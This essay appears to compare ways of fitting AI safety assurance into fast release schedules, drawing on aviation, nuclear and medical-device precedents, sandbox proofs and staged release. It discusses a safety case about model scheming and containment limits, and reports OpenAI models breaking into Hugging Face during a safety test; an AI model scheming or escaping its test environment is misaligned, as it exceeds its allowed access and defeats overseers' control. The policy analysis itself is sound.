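Reusing evidence saves time only if the original argument was sound. Google's safety case assumed that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* challenges this assumption with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. If Google had reused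 the argument for Gemini 3, it would have repeated the mistake, and running the tests faster would not have exposed it.

Developers could also have AI draft the safety case, but they might lose some of its value. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer expects safety cases to help mostly by making the researchers who write them think more clearly.

### The case for changing the schedule

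Others would delay releases rather than give up the assurance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the models should have to pass technical testing before release. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

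Schedules have been delayed for safety before. The FAA kept finished airliners on the ground for 20 months, and Canada's regulator held up a finished reactor at Darlington. Both could do this because nobody could operate the product without permission. Even with that power in place, schedule pressure can weaken safety work, as it did when Boeing cut its testing. Delay can also cause deaths, as it probably did among American patients who waited four years for the Sapien heart valve.

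How much developers would have to slow their releases depends on what assurance people want. If METR repeated its 11-week assessment from scratch for every model, Anthropic would need to add only four days to its median interval between releases, and OpenAI three weeks. If each model needed a four-year proof with f = 0.17, developers could release one about every eight months. Nobody knows T for a strong safety case for highly capable AI, because nobody has made one.

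Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is longer than the United States' lead over China, so Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

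The older cases can't settle that dispute. An aircraft maker waiting for FAA approval doesn't lose American customers to a rival that skipped it, because the rival's aircraft can't carry them either. A frontier developer that waits can lose customers to its competitors unless the law covers them too. The precedents therefore support an authority imposing a schedule on everyone much more than they support one company deciding to slow down.

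### Approving a range of changes in advance

A reviewer could approve future updates along with the first version, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and define which changes require a new evaluation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing each version with the one before, which is usually easier than arguing from scratch that the new version is safe.

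Comparing each version only with its predecessor can hide gradual decline. If a rule allows each version to fail one more test in a hundred than the last, five releases could add five failures in a hundred without breaking it. Comparing every version with the one the reviewer originally approved would prevent this, and US law requires something similar of companies that use an updated device as a predicate.

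Google already extends some results to later models. If a model stays below an early-warning threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers of its safety case point out that Google is trying to improve some of the abilities the case says the model lacks, such as awareness of its own situation, because they make the product more useful.

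Reviewers who approve changes in advance give up the chance to judge each result before release. This works for updates with predictable effects, such as a change to a display or retrained software that reads scans. It works poorly for a much more capable model, because its most important new abilities may be ones nobody thought to include in the plan.

### Assessing during development

Starting the assessment earlier can remove a lot of waiting without removing any checks, as the FAA's early reviews of the modified 737 MAX did. For AI, starting early can also catch harm from a model's internal use.

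Testing early gives assessors less certainty about the finished model, because training continues after the tests. It also makes them somewhat less independent, because they rely on the company for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the developers' good side. Early testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, so assessors need a secure environment before they begin.

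### Assuring the surroundings

Those surroundings can stay the same while the models change, so a proof about them can last. Some practical evidence that this works comes from the DARPA programme that flew seL4 on a helicopter. Professional attackers started with full control of a Linux system running on the kernel. Klein and colleagues report that the attackers could not break out of it or disrupt the rest of the aircraft's system, although the same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. The test doesn't prove security, but the attackers needed only a flaw in the isolation to succeed.

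The xv6 proof shows what such a guarantee leaves out. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox that can run any program, verified or not. The kernel stays safe, and the program can alter files only through those already open to it. But the program can write to the screen, so once someone runs it, the theorem doesn't restrict what the screen shows until the machine restarts. The program could display a fake command prompt, for example. A sandboxed language model could likewise give a user dangerous advice without violating any proven property.

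The surroundings must also stay fairly stable. Each new tool a developer connects to its model changes them, and may need a new specification as well as a new proof. If developers add tools as often as they release models, much of the saving disappears.

### Releasing more slowly

Of these remedies, only longer intervals between releases give every stage more time, including the reading and arguing that agents have not shortened. They also delay the benefits of newer models for users, and a developer loses money and perhaps its lead. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes would not lengthen the intervals, because it doesn't apply to releases. More time is also of limited use without a good method. METR objected to the questions in Anthropic's staff survey, and a longer survey with the same questions would have produced little more information.

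A developer could release a model in stages instead of holding it back completely. For updated world models, Yu describes running the new version in the background or giving it limited authority at first, while engineers record its errors and how often they have to intervene. A frontier developer could do the same with a small group of customers. This would delay the full release by weeks instead of years and produce evidence from real use, the kind of evidence METR relied on when it judged Opus 4.6. The first customers would bear some of the risk, but far fewer people would be exposed than in a full release.
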